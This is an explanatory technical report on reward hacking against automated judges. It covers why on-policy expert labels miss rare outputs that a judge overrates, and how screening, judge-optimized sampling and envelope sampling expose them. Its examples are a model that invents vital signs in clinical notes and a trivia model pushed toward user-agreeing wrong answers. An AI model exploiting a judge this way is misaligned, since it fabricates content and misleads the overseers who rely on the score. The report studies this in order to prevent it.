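# Finding a judge's errors on rare outputs: why on-policy sampling misses them and how off-policy sampling can reach them

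## Judges, true rewards and training against a judge

A large language model first learns to predict text. In post-training, its developers then adjust it so that its answers do well on some measure of quality. The measure people care about is often slow and expensive, such as having a physician check a drafted clinical note against the transcript of the visit or a lawyer verify a legal brief. Training requires thousands of scores, so developers often replace the expert with a cheap automated scorer, such as a second language model with written grading instructions. The automated scorer is the *judge* (j), and the assessment it replaces is the *true reward* (h). The two can agree on almost everything the model normally writes but differ sharply on a few unusual outputs, and training against the judge can make those outputs common.

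*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical note-writing. In the transcript of one visit, the doctor's only comment on the patient's vital signs is that they "look completely normal". A language model, told to include only what someone had stated, drafted a note that records a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. Nobody had mentioned these numbers. The judge, a small model (Qwen3-8B) with a nine-item checklist for complete documentation, scored the note 18 out of 18. The reference reviewer scored it 0.5 out of 1, the grade for notes that need substantial corrections, and counted six invented vital values and twelve unsupported claims.

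The judge had the transcript in its input, but the relevant line of its checklist reads "Vital signs documented", and the note did document vital signs.

The reference reviewer in this case was GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger language model from OpenAI, because physicians could not review thousands of notes. The "true reward" here therefore comes from a better judge, and its score of 0.5 is evidence about the note rather than a clinical verdict. The note came from a model that had already trained against the checklist. Before that training, the model made this error far less often, inventing three or more vital values in one of 64 notes.

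### Why developers use a judge

Training uses language-model judges instead of human experts mainly because experts take too long. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with seven clinicians who had graded summaries of patient records. A clinician took about 600 seconds per evaluation, while the best judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. That judge's agreement with the clinicians was strong, at 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training can require thousands of evaluations. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), one short run of 100 steps, which trained a small model on mathematics problems, used 25,600 scored answers. At ten minutes each, an expert would need more than 4,200 hours to score them.

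Judges of this kind are now common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number, which extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks with no single correct answer. The method depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

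High average agreement doesn't settle that quality. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models against experts on German hospital texts, and argue that pooled agreement figures hide the failures that matter clinically. When flagging errors in letters to patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and the prompt. Croxford's study used different models, texts and languages, so both results can stand, and its agreement of 0.818 leaves plenty of room for a few gross mistakes.

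### Calibrated and miscalibrated judges

In the strict sense used by Agnihotri and Kapoor, a judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct, and if this remains true as training changes the model. The second condition is harder to meet. Their own judge did well on the full set of problems, but when they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, it gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers of which 17% were correct. A judge's calibration therefore depends on which outputs it is measured on.

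Dandapanthula and colleagues use the word more loosely. They call a judge miscalibrated wherever j differs from h, whether or not the scores are probabilities, and the rest of this report does the same. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the judge's score while the true reward stagnates or falls.

How much a developer should worry about a judge's errors depends largely on which outputs it misjudges, since training does not treat all outputs alike. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls post-training "Robust to Erroneous Rewards", and that may well be right for many errors.

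### Label, correct, train

Suppose a team has a model, a judge it only partly trusts, and money for a few dozen expert reviews. The *base model* (π) is the model before training against the judge. For a given prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe what the team can do in three steps.

1. Choose a *query distribution* (ρ), draw n outputs from it, and have the expert assess each one. Each assessment is a *label*.
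2. Change the judge in the light of the labels. This is *recalibration*, and it yields a corrected judge (r).
3. Train the base model against r.

The protocol does not specify how to carry out the second step. In the clinical work, a language model rewrote the checklist after seeing eight labelled notes. In a simpler setting, the expert's score replaces the judge's score on every labelled output, and the other outputs keep the judge's score.

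We are mainly concerned with the choice of ρ. An *on-policy sample* is an output drawn from the current model, which before training is the base model. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever picks the actions, here the language model. An *off-policy sample* comes from anywhere else, such as a differently trained model, a stronger model, or a deliberately reweighted version of the original distribution. Setting ρ = π is the natural and common default. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose an off-policy alternative, the envelope distribution, designed to cover the models that training might produce.

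Another defence against reward hacking is to train in rounds, collecting fresh human comparisons of the latest model's outputs and retraining the reward before each new one. Each round requires a new batch of labels and a new training run. The three-step protocol is instead meant to correct the judge's errors before the main run begins.

### What training does to the probabilities

Training against a reward f normally has two aims in tension. It should raise the average reward, and it should keep the model close to where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the second aim: without it the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward. The standard objective is to choose the distribution μ that maximizes

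E_μ[f] − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π).

Here E_μ[f] is the average reward under μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(x)·log(μ(x)/π(x)), measures how far μ has moved from the base model π, and is zero only if the two are identical. The number β is the *optimization pressure*; the larger it is, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the base model.

This problem has an exact solution, the *exponential tilt*:

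π_f(x) = π(x)·e^(βf(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y)·e^(βf(y)).

The distribution π_f is π with each output's probability multiplied by e^(βf) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, written π_f ∝ π·e^(βf). Substituting π(x)·e^(βf(x)) = Z·π_f(x) turns the objective into (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π_f). The first term does not depend on μ, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when μ = π_f, so π_f maximizes the objective.

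A made-up example with two possible notes shows the size of the effect. The base model writes an honest note 98% of the time and a note with invented vital signs 2% of the time. The judge scores the honest note 0.8 and the invented one 1.0. The true rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. The tilt multiplies the odds of the invented note by e^(0.2β), which gives:

| β | Share of invented notes | Average judge score | Average true reward |
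|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 89% | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The judge's scores improve steadily from top to bottom. Training the model against the true reward at β = 20 instead would have reduced the share of invented notes to about 0.005%.

This calculation depends only on the differences between scores. If a judge overrates every output by the same amount, the extra factor cancels in the rescaling, and the trained model is exactly the same as it would be with a perfect judge. Errors do damage when the judge overrates some outputs relative to others.

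A calculation close to this one is possible with a real model. Dandapanthula and colleagues restricted a model to two answers per trivia question, the correct one and the wrong one that the user believed, and used a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. This let them read π off the model and compute the tilt exactly. The tilt at β = 4 raised the rate of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. Nobody can compute the tilt this way for long texts, and practical algorithms run for a limited number of steps and only approximate it. The *judge-optimized model* (π_j) is the model that results from training against the uncorrected judge. In the theory, it is the exact tilt by j.

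In this report, β is the optimization pressure, but many papers use β for its inverse, the coefficient on the KL penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this, so its tilt is exp(r/β) and a small β means strong optimization. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 in that paper is an optimization pressure of 10 here. Liu and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the penalty coefficient τ.

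### Best-of-N

A team can also optimize against a judge without changing the model's weights. *Best-of-N* draws N outputs from the base model for the same prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

In the two-note example, best-of-N returns the invented note whenever at least one of the N drafts contains invented vital signs. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 28% for N = 16 and 73% for N = 64. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so an invented note with a score of 0.81 would win as surely as one with 1.0, but under the tilt the size of the gap between the two notes' scores matters a great deal.

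A softened version of best-of-N connects it to the exponential tilt. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this version, which draws N outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(βf). As β goes to infinity it becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at β = 0 it is a plain draw from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for fixed β, it approaches the exponential tilt as N grows, with the KL divergence between them shrinking in proportion to 1/N. Ordinary best-of-N has no such guarantee, but it can still behave like the tilt in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-N with an approximate tilt over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and the gain in true reward followed the same law as it grew with the amount of comparison data used to train the reward model.

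### Three uses of "tail", two of "on-policy"

Papers on this subject use "tail" to mean different things. Sometimes it means outputs that the model is unlikely to produce, and sometimes it means the upper end of the reward scale. Zhang and colleagues use the second meaning in "high-reward tail", where a reward must distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, though they add that such responses are also rare under the base model.

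Safety evaluation focuses on harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also study dangerous responses that a small test misses but that appear over billions of real queries.

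The errors that matter for training against a judge are on outputs that are rare under the model and that the judge scores near the top of its scale. If the judge gives a rare output a low score, the tilt makes it rarer. If the judge overrates a common output, any ordinary batch of labels will expose the mistake. The note with the invented blood pressure is rare and scored highly, so neither safeguard applies. Whether an error matters in this sense doesn't depend on how harmful the output is. An invented normal temperature may hurt nobody, and a dangerous answer may get a low score from the judge, in which case training suppresses it.

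The term "on-policy" needs similar care, because researchers also use it for the samples that drive training updates. Algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE draw new responses from the model as it changes, score them, and use the scores to adjust the model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that this kind of on-policy sampling generally helps, most of all when the starting model rarely produces the best responses. Tajwar and colleagues point out that a reward model scores these responses and no human sees them, so their finding is not a reason to send on-policy samples to the experts. It concerns how to optimize a given reward efficiently, which doesn't help if the reward is wrong.

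The two choices are independent. In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained every model on comparisons from the same fixed pool of 256 base-model notes and varied the source of the eight notes that received labels.

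## Why samples from the model miss rare judge errors that training then exploits

Sampling from the model itself (ρ = π) is a sensible way to learn how the judge does on normal outputs, but it rarely finds errors on outputs that the model almost never writes.

### How many labels it takes to see one error

Suppose the base model produces a badly overrated output with probability ε, and the expert recognizes every such output. If the n samples in a batch are independent, the batch contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, a batch of 200 contains none 82% of the time.

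A clean batch does rule out high error rates. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for small medical trials, shows that if n patients have no adverse event, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the event's probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a clean batch of 200 outputs, that limit is 1.5%, fifteen times the true rate in this example, so the team can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

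If a fraction ε = 0.001 of the model's outputs are bad, the chance that n labeled samples include none of them is (1 − ε)^n. The team needs about 3,000 labels to bring that chance down to 5%. At the ten minutes per review that Croxford and colleagues measured for clinicians, this takes 500 hours of expert work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 would complete StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, without one harmful output 73% of the time. The largest suite in that review has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to bring that chance below 5%.

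Label budgets for correcting a judge are often far smaller. The clinical experiment used eight labels per judge. About one in 64 notes from the base model invented three or more vital signs, so a random sample of eight would include no such note 88% of the time.

### A judge that agrees almost perfectly

An error this rare matters mainly if it becomes more common. Dandapanthula and colleagues show what happens then, using a small model that can be solved exactly. The model has one good output, g, which represents all the equally good answers, and K different bad outputs.

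| Output | Probability under π | True reward h | Judge's score j |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good output g | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the K bad outputs | ε/K | −1 | γ |

The margin γ is positive, so the judge prefers every bad output to the good one. The judge errs only on the bad outputs, where h − j = −(1 + γ). The base model produces a bad output with probability ε, so the average error, or bias, is −ε(1 + γ), and the mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the bias is −0.002 and the mean squared error is 0.004, although the error on any single bad output has magnitude 2. Both averages shrink in proportion to ε, so the judge looks more accurate when bad outputs are rarer.

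Correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores can also miss rare errors. It would reveal them in this bare model, where the two scores vary only where they disagree, so their correlation is −1. But real outputs also differ in ways that a judge gets right, which raises the correlation. Suppose ordinary quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge tracks this variation perfectly, and bad outputs have the same distribution of ordinary quality as the rest. The correlation is then 0.95, and it is exactly 1 in a batch with no bad outputs.

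*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found, in experiments with learned reward models, that accuracy alone is sometimes not enough to predict how badly optimization will go. Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because average accuracy describes the outputs used to fit or check the reward, while optimization moves the model towards outputs where the reward's error is large and positive.

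### What training does to one output in a thousand

As in the earlier example of the two notes, the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output, here by e^(βγ). They go from ε/(1 − ε) to

(ε/(1 − ε)) · e^(βγ).

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, an optimization pressure of β = 4 raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to about 5%. The share reaches one half at β ≈ 6.9 and about 96% at β = 10. At β = 10, the judge's average score has risen from 0.001 to 0.96, while the average true reward has fallen from −0.001 to −0.96.

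Bad outputs make up half of the trained model's outputs when β = (1/γ)·log((1 − ε)/ε), so the optimization pressure β needed to reach that point grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. If their initial frequency ε falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the required β only doubles, from 6.9/γ to 13.8/γ, while the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rises from 3,000 to 3 million.

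The trivia experiment follows the same pattern. Dandapanthula and colleagues started from the base model's 3.1% rate of wrong answers and repeated the calculation at several values of β, first with the original judge and then with a judge corrected on 64 on-policy labels.

| β | Wrong answers, original judge | Wrong answers, judge corrected on 64 on-policy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% |
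| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% |

Nearly all of the 64 labels landed on correct answers, which the judge didn't overrate, so correcting them changed almost nothing.

Judges may also be wrong most often on rare outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a model toward rare outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. This applies more to reward models that learn from examples than to a judge that follows a written checklist, as the clinical judge did.

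### The overoptimization curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward rises and then falls under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, before anyone had linked this pattern to the choice of labels. The paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, trained smaller proxies on its preferences, and optimized models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies. The gain in true reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d = √KL is the distance from the starting model and a and b are fitted to each proxy. The best-of-N curve, fitted on data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

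Gao and colleagues considered a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises, but by less than the proxy. They observed the true reward falling, so they concluded that the noise must have had some other distribution or that something other than noise was at work. A small set of outputs that the proxy scores far too high is one departure from these assumptions, and it makes the true reward fall in the small model above.

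The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also accounted for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of D, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or D. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then increase that gain by only about 40%. The experiments drew their comparisons from ordinary samples of the base model, so this also estimates how slowly the gain grows with more on-policy data. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so it doesn't cover the worst case, in which a few outputs are grossly overrated.

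### Why one sighting is not a repair

The 3,000-label calculation was for finding one bad output. If the bad outputs come in many kinds, the team has to find more than one.

The small model corrects the judge only on labelled outputs, so a label on one kind of bad output doesn't correct the judge's errors on the other K − 1 kinds. With K = 50 and, as before, ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 10, correcting one kind lowers the share of bad outputs after training from 95.7% to 95.6%. Correcting 49 of the 50 still leaves it at 31%, even though the remaining kind had a probability of only 0.00002 under the base model.

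*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on a closely related quantity, the total probability of all failure modes that a test has not yet revealed. The bound remains valid as testing continues. The paper checked it in 1,000 simulated tests, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961. The bound suits a model that is about to be deployed without further training. It is less reassuring before training against a judge, because the tilt can multiply the probability of unseen failures by e^(βγ), which is about 22,000 in the example.

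Sampling until every kind of bad output has appeared is the coupon collector's problem. Suppose every draw is a bad output and all K kinds are equally likely. When i kinds are still missing, a draw finds a new one with probability i/K, so finding one takes K/i draws on average. The expected total is K·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which grows like K·log K and is about 225 for K = 50. On-policy, only a fraction ε of draws are bad, so with ε = 0.001 the expected total is 225/0.001, or 225,000.

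Dandapanthula and colleagues turn this into a theorem about n independent labels. Each part holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

- With on-policy labels, if K ≥ 8·log(1/δ) and n ≤ (K/2ε)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))), the trained model produces bad outputs with probability at least A/(A + 1 − ε), where A = 4·log(1/δ)·ε·e^(βγ)/K.
- With labels from the envelope distribution, n ≥ 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) is enough to cover every bad output. The corrected judge then equals the true reward, and the probability of a bad output after training falls to εe^(−β)/(1 − ε + εe^(−β)).
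- For any query distribution whatever, if n ≤ (K/2)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))), training fails at least as badly as in the on-policy case.

On-policy labelling needs on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels. The best possible query needs only on the order of K·log K, and the envelope achieves this rate.

With K = 50, δ = 0.05 and the other values as before, the first part of the theorem applies to budgets of up to about 18,400 on-policy labels. A team that collected that many would still, with 95% confidence, end up with a model that is bad at least 84% of the time. The second part requires about 705 envelope labels. The third rules out only budgets of 18 or fewer, a weak bound when there are 50 things to find. The theorem is much more informative about how the number of labels needed grows than about exactly how many to collect.

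### What the theorem depends on

Real corrections often generalize from one kind of error to others, contrary to the most important assumption here. For example, an editor who sees one invented blood pressure can add a rule to the checklist against inventing any number, and that one label may deal with all 50 kinds.

If labelling one bad output corrects the judge on all of them, the factor K·log K disappears for every query, but the factor 1/ε remains. On-policy labelling still needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding the first bad output, while a query that draws bad outputs half the time needs five. Generalization from one bad output to another means both methods need fewer labels, but it doesn't close the gap between them.

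Generalization from common outputs to rare ones could close the gap. An expert might mark down an ordinary note for one unsupported claim, and the resulting rule might also penalize invented vital signs, which nobody had seen during labelling. The clinical experiment shows some sign of this. Checklists rewritten from eight ordinary notes gained rules about sticking to the transcript, but they penalized invented vital signs less than checklists rewritten from envelope samples did. The theorem doesn't address how often such a rule is strong enough, because its correction rule assumes that this generalization doesn't happen.

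The number of labels needed also depends on whether a repeated text counts as a new label. The model has a single good output, so a team that reviewed each distinct text only once could label everything in it with K + 1 reviews, whichever query it used. For long texts this saves little, because a model rarely writes the same note twice and each of the 999 good notes in a thousand needs its own review.

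Outputs did repeat in the trivia experiment, which had 58 questions with two answers each, or 116 possible labels. Collecting all of them took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model, a ratio close to 1/ε for a base model that is wrong 3.1% of the time. Skipping repeats would have avoided most of this work, but the first 58 distinct on-policy labels were mostly for correct answers, and the error after training was still 36.9%, compared with 37.7% with no labels.

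The remaining assumptions seem less critical. The theorem assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, that training is an exact tilt, and that all bad outputs are equally likely and equally overrated. It also requires enough optimization pressure for the judge-optimized model to produce bad outputs at least half the time, and a similar condition on the envelope's own parameters. With less pressure, a missed error does less damage, so finding it matters less.

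### Errors at the top of the reward scale

So far the judge has made one kind of mistake, on a small set of outputs. Zhang and colleagues ask more generally where on the reward scale a judge's errors do the most harm.

Their theorem makes three assumptions. The true reward of a base-model output, for a given prompt, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The judge's score is a function f of the true reward, and the scores have the same uniform distribution. Training is an exact tilt. The first assumption is natural if one reads the reward as a percentile among the base model's outputs. In the notation used here, with β as the strength of the tilt, the average true reward after training is

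β/(e^β − 1) · ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·e^(βu) du.

Here u is the judge's score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the outputs that receive it. The KL divergence from the base model does not depend on f, so an accurate judge and a useless one move the model equally far, but toward different outputs. The factor e^(βu) concentrates the trained model on outputs with high scores. At β = 10, outputs in the top tenth of the judge's scores make up about 63% of what the trained model produces, while those in the bottom half make up less than 1%.

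A judge that overrates bad outputs can do more harm in training than one that underrates good outputs, even when both have the same error on base-model samples. Suppose one judge gives its top tenth of scores to the worst tenth of outputs and scores everything else slightly too low, while another gives its bottom tenth of scores to the best tenth of outputs and scores everything else slightly too high. Both have a mean squared error of 0.09 on base-model samples. The untrained model's average true reward is 0.50, and training at β = 10 with an accurate judge would raise it to 0.90. Training with the judge that underrates the best outputs still raises it to 0.80, but training with the judge that overrates the worst outputs lowers it to 0.37.

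Zhang and colleagues calculated similar curves and found that a judge that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly comes close to the best achievable result at moderate KL, even if it misgrades most responses. They use this to argue for building scoring rubrics from excellent responses.

The theorem supports the view that errors at high scores dominate, but its assumptions exclude the worst version of the problem. Because f is a function of the true reward, two equally poor notes must receive the same score, so the judge cannot score most poor notes correctly and overrate only the few with invented vital signs. And because the scores are uniformly distributed, the judge cannot score a few outputs far above all the others. At β = 10, the tilt can then multiply the probability of any output by at most about 10, so a set with a probability of 0.1% can grow to at most about 1%. In the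 model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the same β raises a set of that size to 96%, because the bad outputs score well above everything else. A rare error can therefore grow more when fewer ordinary outputs score nearly as high as the overrated ones.

### When the judge underrates typical outputs

If training makes the overrated outputs more common, an obvious remedy is to label samples from the judge-optimized model π_j. This works very well in the small model. At β = 10, about 96% of draws from π_j are bad and the 50 kinds of bad output are equally likely, so covering them all takes about 235 draws on average, almost as few as with the best possible query.

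Sampling from the trained model π_j misses the judge's errors on outputs that training makes rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues give an example in which the judge underrates the base model's typical outputs and is right about the rest. Samples from the base model reveal the error immediately. But training drives π_j away from those outputs, so its samples come only from the region where the judge and the expert agree. The expert's labels on these samples therefore provide no evidence that the judge needs correcting, and the trained model continues to avoid the outputs that the expert prefers.

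Suppose 90% of the base model's notes are concise and leave out any section the visit didn't cover. The expert scores these notes 1.0, but the judge scores them 0.3 because of the missing sections. The other 10% are padded notes, which the expert and the judge both score 0.8. At β = 20, the judge-optimized model π_j writes a concise note about once in 2,450 attempts, so a batch of 200 labeled notes from π_j has a 92% chance of containing none. A single on-policy label, on a note from the base model, has a 90% chance of exposing the judge's mistake.

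On-policy labels are also good at catching a less extreme error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The familiar error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. But giving a bad output a mediocre score can also hold training back, if the starting model produces that output more often than it produces the best one. In that case, the bad output is also more likely than the best one to appear in an ordinary on-policy batch.

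In the concise notes example, training raises the judge's average score from 0.35 to 0.80 and lowers the true reward from 0.98 to 0.80. Overrated rare outputs also make the score rise and the true reward fall. A team therefore can't tell from the judge's scores alone which error is present, and if it has to order its labels before the main training run, it needs to allow for both.

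## Choosing which outputs to send for labelling

Expert labels cost much more than outputs, so a team can generate far more outputs than it could ever label. Croxford and colleagues' clinicians took ten minutes per evaluation, whereas a language model can draft a thousand notes unattended and a judge can score each one for a few cents. The team can use a cheap signal to pick the few outputs that the expert will see, and the choice of signal largely determines which of the judge's errors the labels reveal.

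### Labelling the judge's favourites

The simplest signal is the judge's own score. Best-of-N, which can be used to optimize against a judge, can also select outputs for labelling if the team sends the expert only the highest-scoring output from each batch of N. Suppose a fraction ε of outputs are bad and the judge ranks every bad output above every good one. The expert then sees a bad output whenever the batch contains one, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, or 63% for ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000. A randomly chosen output would be bad 0.1% of the time.

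At this rate the team needs to label about 1.6 drafts on average to find its first bad output, which takes a clinician 16 minutes. With random sampling, it would need to label 1,000 on average, which takes 167 hours. Screening also requires the team to generate about 1,600 drafts and have the judge score each one. The scores would cost about $80 at the 5 cents each that Croxford and colleagues reported. If the clinician labelled eight screened drafts, the number used in the clinical experiment, the team would find at least one bad output 99.97% of the time.

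These figures assume that no good output scores as high as the bad ones, but a judge with a short checklist produces many ties. The note with the invented vital signs scored 18 out of 18, and a note with nothing invented can do the same. If a tenth of the ordinary notes also get full marks, a random pick from the top-scoring notes is bad only 1% of the time, which is still ten times the rate from random sampling. A finer score can break some of the ties. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues scored each output by averaging the three possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. This helps with screening only if the finer score also tends to be higher for the bad outputs.

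Increasing N can make some errors harder to find. Suppose the judge makes two kinds of error, each with a rate of 0.001, and scores kind A above kind B. With N = 1,000, the label goes to an A 63% of the time and to a B 23% of the time. With N = 10,000, nearly every batch contains an A, so only about one label in 22,000 goes to a B. A team that expects several kinds of error should probably vary N from label to label.

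Screening also can't find errors that are too rare, because taking the best of N outputs raises the probability of any one output by at most a factor of N. At N = 1,000, an error with a base rate of one in a million would appear in at most one in a thousand labelled outputs. Training has no such limit. If the judge overrates that error by one point, as in the small model with γ = 1, an optimization pressure of β = 15 raises its share from one in a million to 77%.

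### Training once against the uncorrected judge

To find errors that rare, the team can train the base model against the current judge and send samples from the trained model, π_j, to the expert. The team trains π_j only to see where the judge's errors would lead, and doesn't intend to deploy it. This requires one extra training run before labelling starts.

Samples from π_j concentrate on the most overrated kind of error. For any two outputs a and b, the exponential tilt gives

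π_j(a)/π_j(b) = (π(a)/π(b)) · e^(β(j(a) − j(b))).

The difference between the two scores is in the exponent, so a moderately higher score makes an output far more frequent. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that gives four rare bad outputs bonuses of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. If the base model produces all four equally often, then at β = 1 the output with the bonus of 8 makes up 94.5% of the bad outputs from π_j, and the one with the bonus of 1.5 makes up 0.14%. At β = 2, the first makes up 99.7%, and the last appears about once in 440,000 bad outputs.

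In the simulation, labels on samples from π_j corrected only one of the four errors, however many labels the team bought. Taking half of the samples from the base model didn't help, since it also rarely produced any of the four bad outputs. The envelope distribution is designed for this situation and gives extra weight to outputs that π_j still rarely produces. In the trivia and clinical experiments, though, the judge seems to have overrated the bad outputs to similar degrees, and labels on samples from π_j worked well.

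A real training run may also turn up fewer errors than the exact tilt. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) overtrained a model against each of three strong reward models, for three times as many steps as gave the best performance. Human judges disagreed with the reward model's preference in 18% to 24% of the pairs of answers. In a related experiment, where a large reward model supplied the true scores, the overtrained model often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Finding an error with about one label in five is still far better than one in a thousand, but the judge learns less from a minor quirk than from a serious fault.

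Like screening, this source misses typical outputs that the judge underrates, because training moves π_j away from them.

### Labelling between rounds of training

After labels have corrected the most overrated error, a new training run would expose the next one. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works roughly this way, with fresh human comparisons collected before each round of training. The first batch of labelled outputs comes from the base model and is on-policy in the ordinary sense. The second comes from the model trained against the first reward, so it resembles a batch from π_j.

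In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers and picked the better answer. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the language model trained against it for 6,000 steps.

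Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. With the fourth round's reward models, it stayed positive at the same distance in all the comparisons of ways to combine labels. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every setup still showed some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, which can show differences at the high end that an average hides. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again as training continued.

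Keeping every label and restarting the language model from its original state each round both mattered a great deal. Training the reward model on all rounds together beat training it on only the newest round, and also beat training it on a mixed sample of constant size, so the amount of data seems to matter as well as its variety. When they continued from the previous round's language model instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A model that has learned to exploit the judge is therefore a useful source of outputs to label but a poor starting point for the next run.

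The whole procedure took 4,000 comparisons and 24,000 training steps. At ten minutes per comparison, experts would need 667 hours and would have to be available at four separate times. The study used small models and simulated labellers, and measured the average gap between the two scores, so it does not show whether four rounds would find an error as rare as one in a thousand.

The expense has led some researchers to look for updates that need no labels. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call retraining the reward model at every round "computationally prohibitive". Their method feeds the language model's internal activations into the reward model and adjusts a small part of the reward model after each training step. It raised the win rate on a standard dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. However, each adjustment is based on the answers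 that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so if a note with invented vital signs has the top score, the update treats it as the good example. The method may help a reward model keep up with a changing language model, but it adds no new information about the true reward.

### Answers from stronger models

A team can also label answers that a stronger model wrote, or improved versions of the base model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but no training, and it quickly produces outputs better than almost anything the base model writes.

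Zhang and colleagues used such answers to improve rubrics. They collected a pool of answers to each prompt, scored them with the current rubric, and took the top two. This is best-of-N screening with a different source of drafts. A language model then described what distinguished the two answers and added it to the rubric as a new criterion. In one comparison the pool came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, and in another from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

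Pairs of answers from the stronger model improved the rubric most on high-quality answers. The original rubric agreed with the reference judge on 40.3% of pairs of high-quality answers, counting ties as errors. One pair from the weaker model raised this to 42.2%, one pair from the stronger model to 45.8%, and four pairs from the stronger model to 49.2%. On lower-quality answers, one pair from the weaker model helped more than one pair from the stronger model, with 67.9% agreement against 66.7%.

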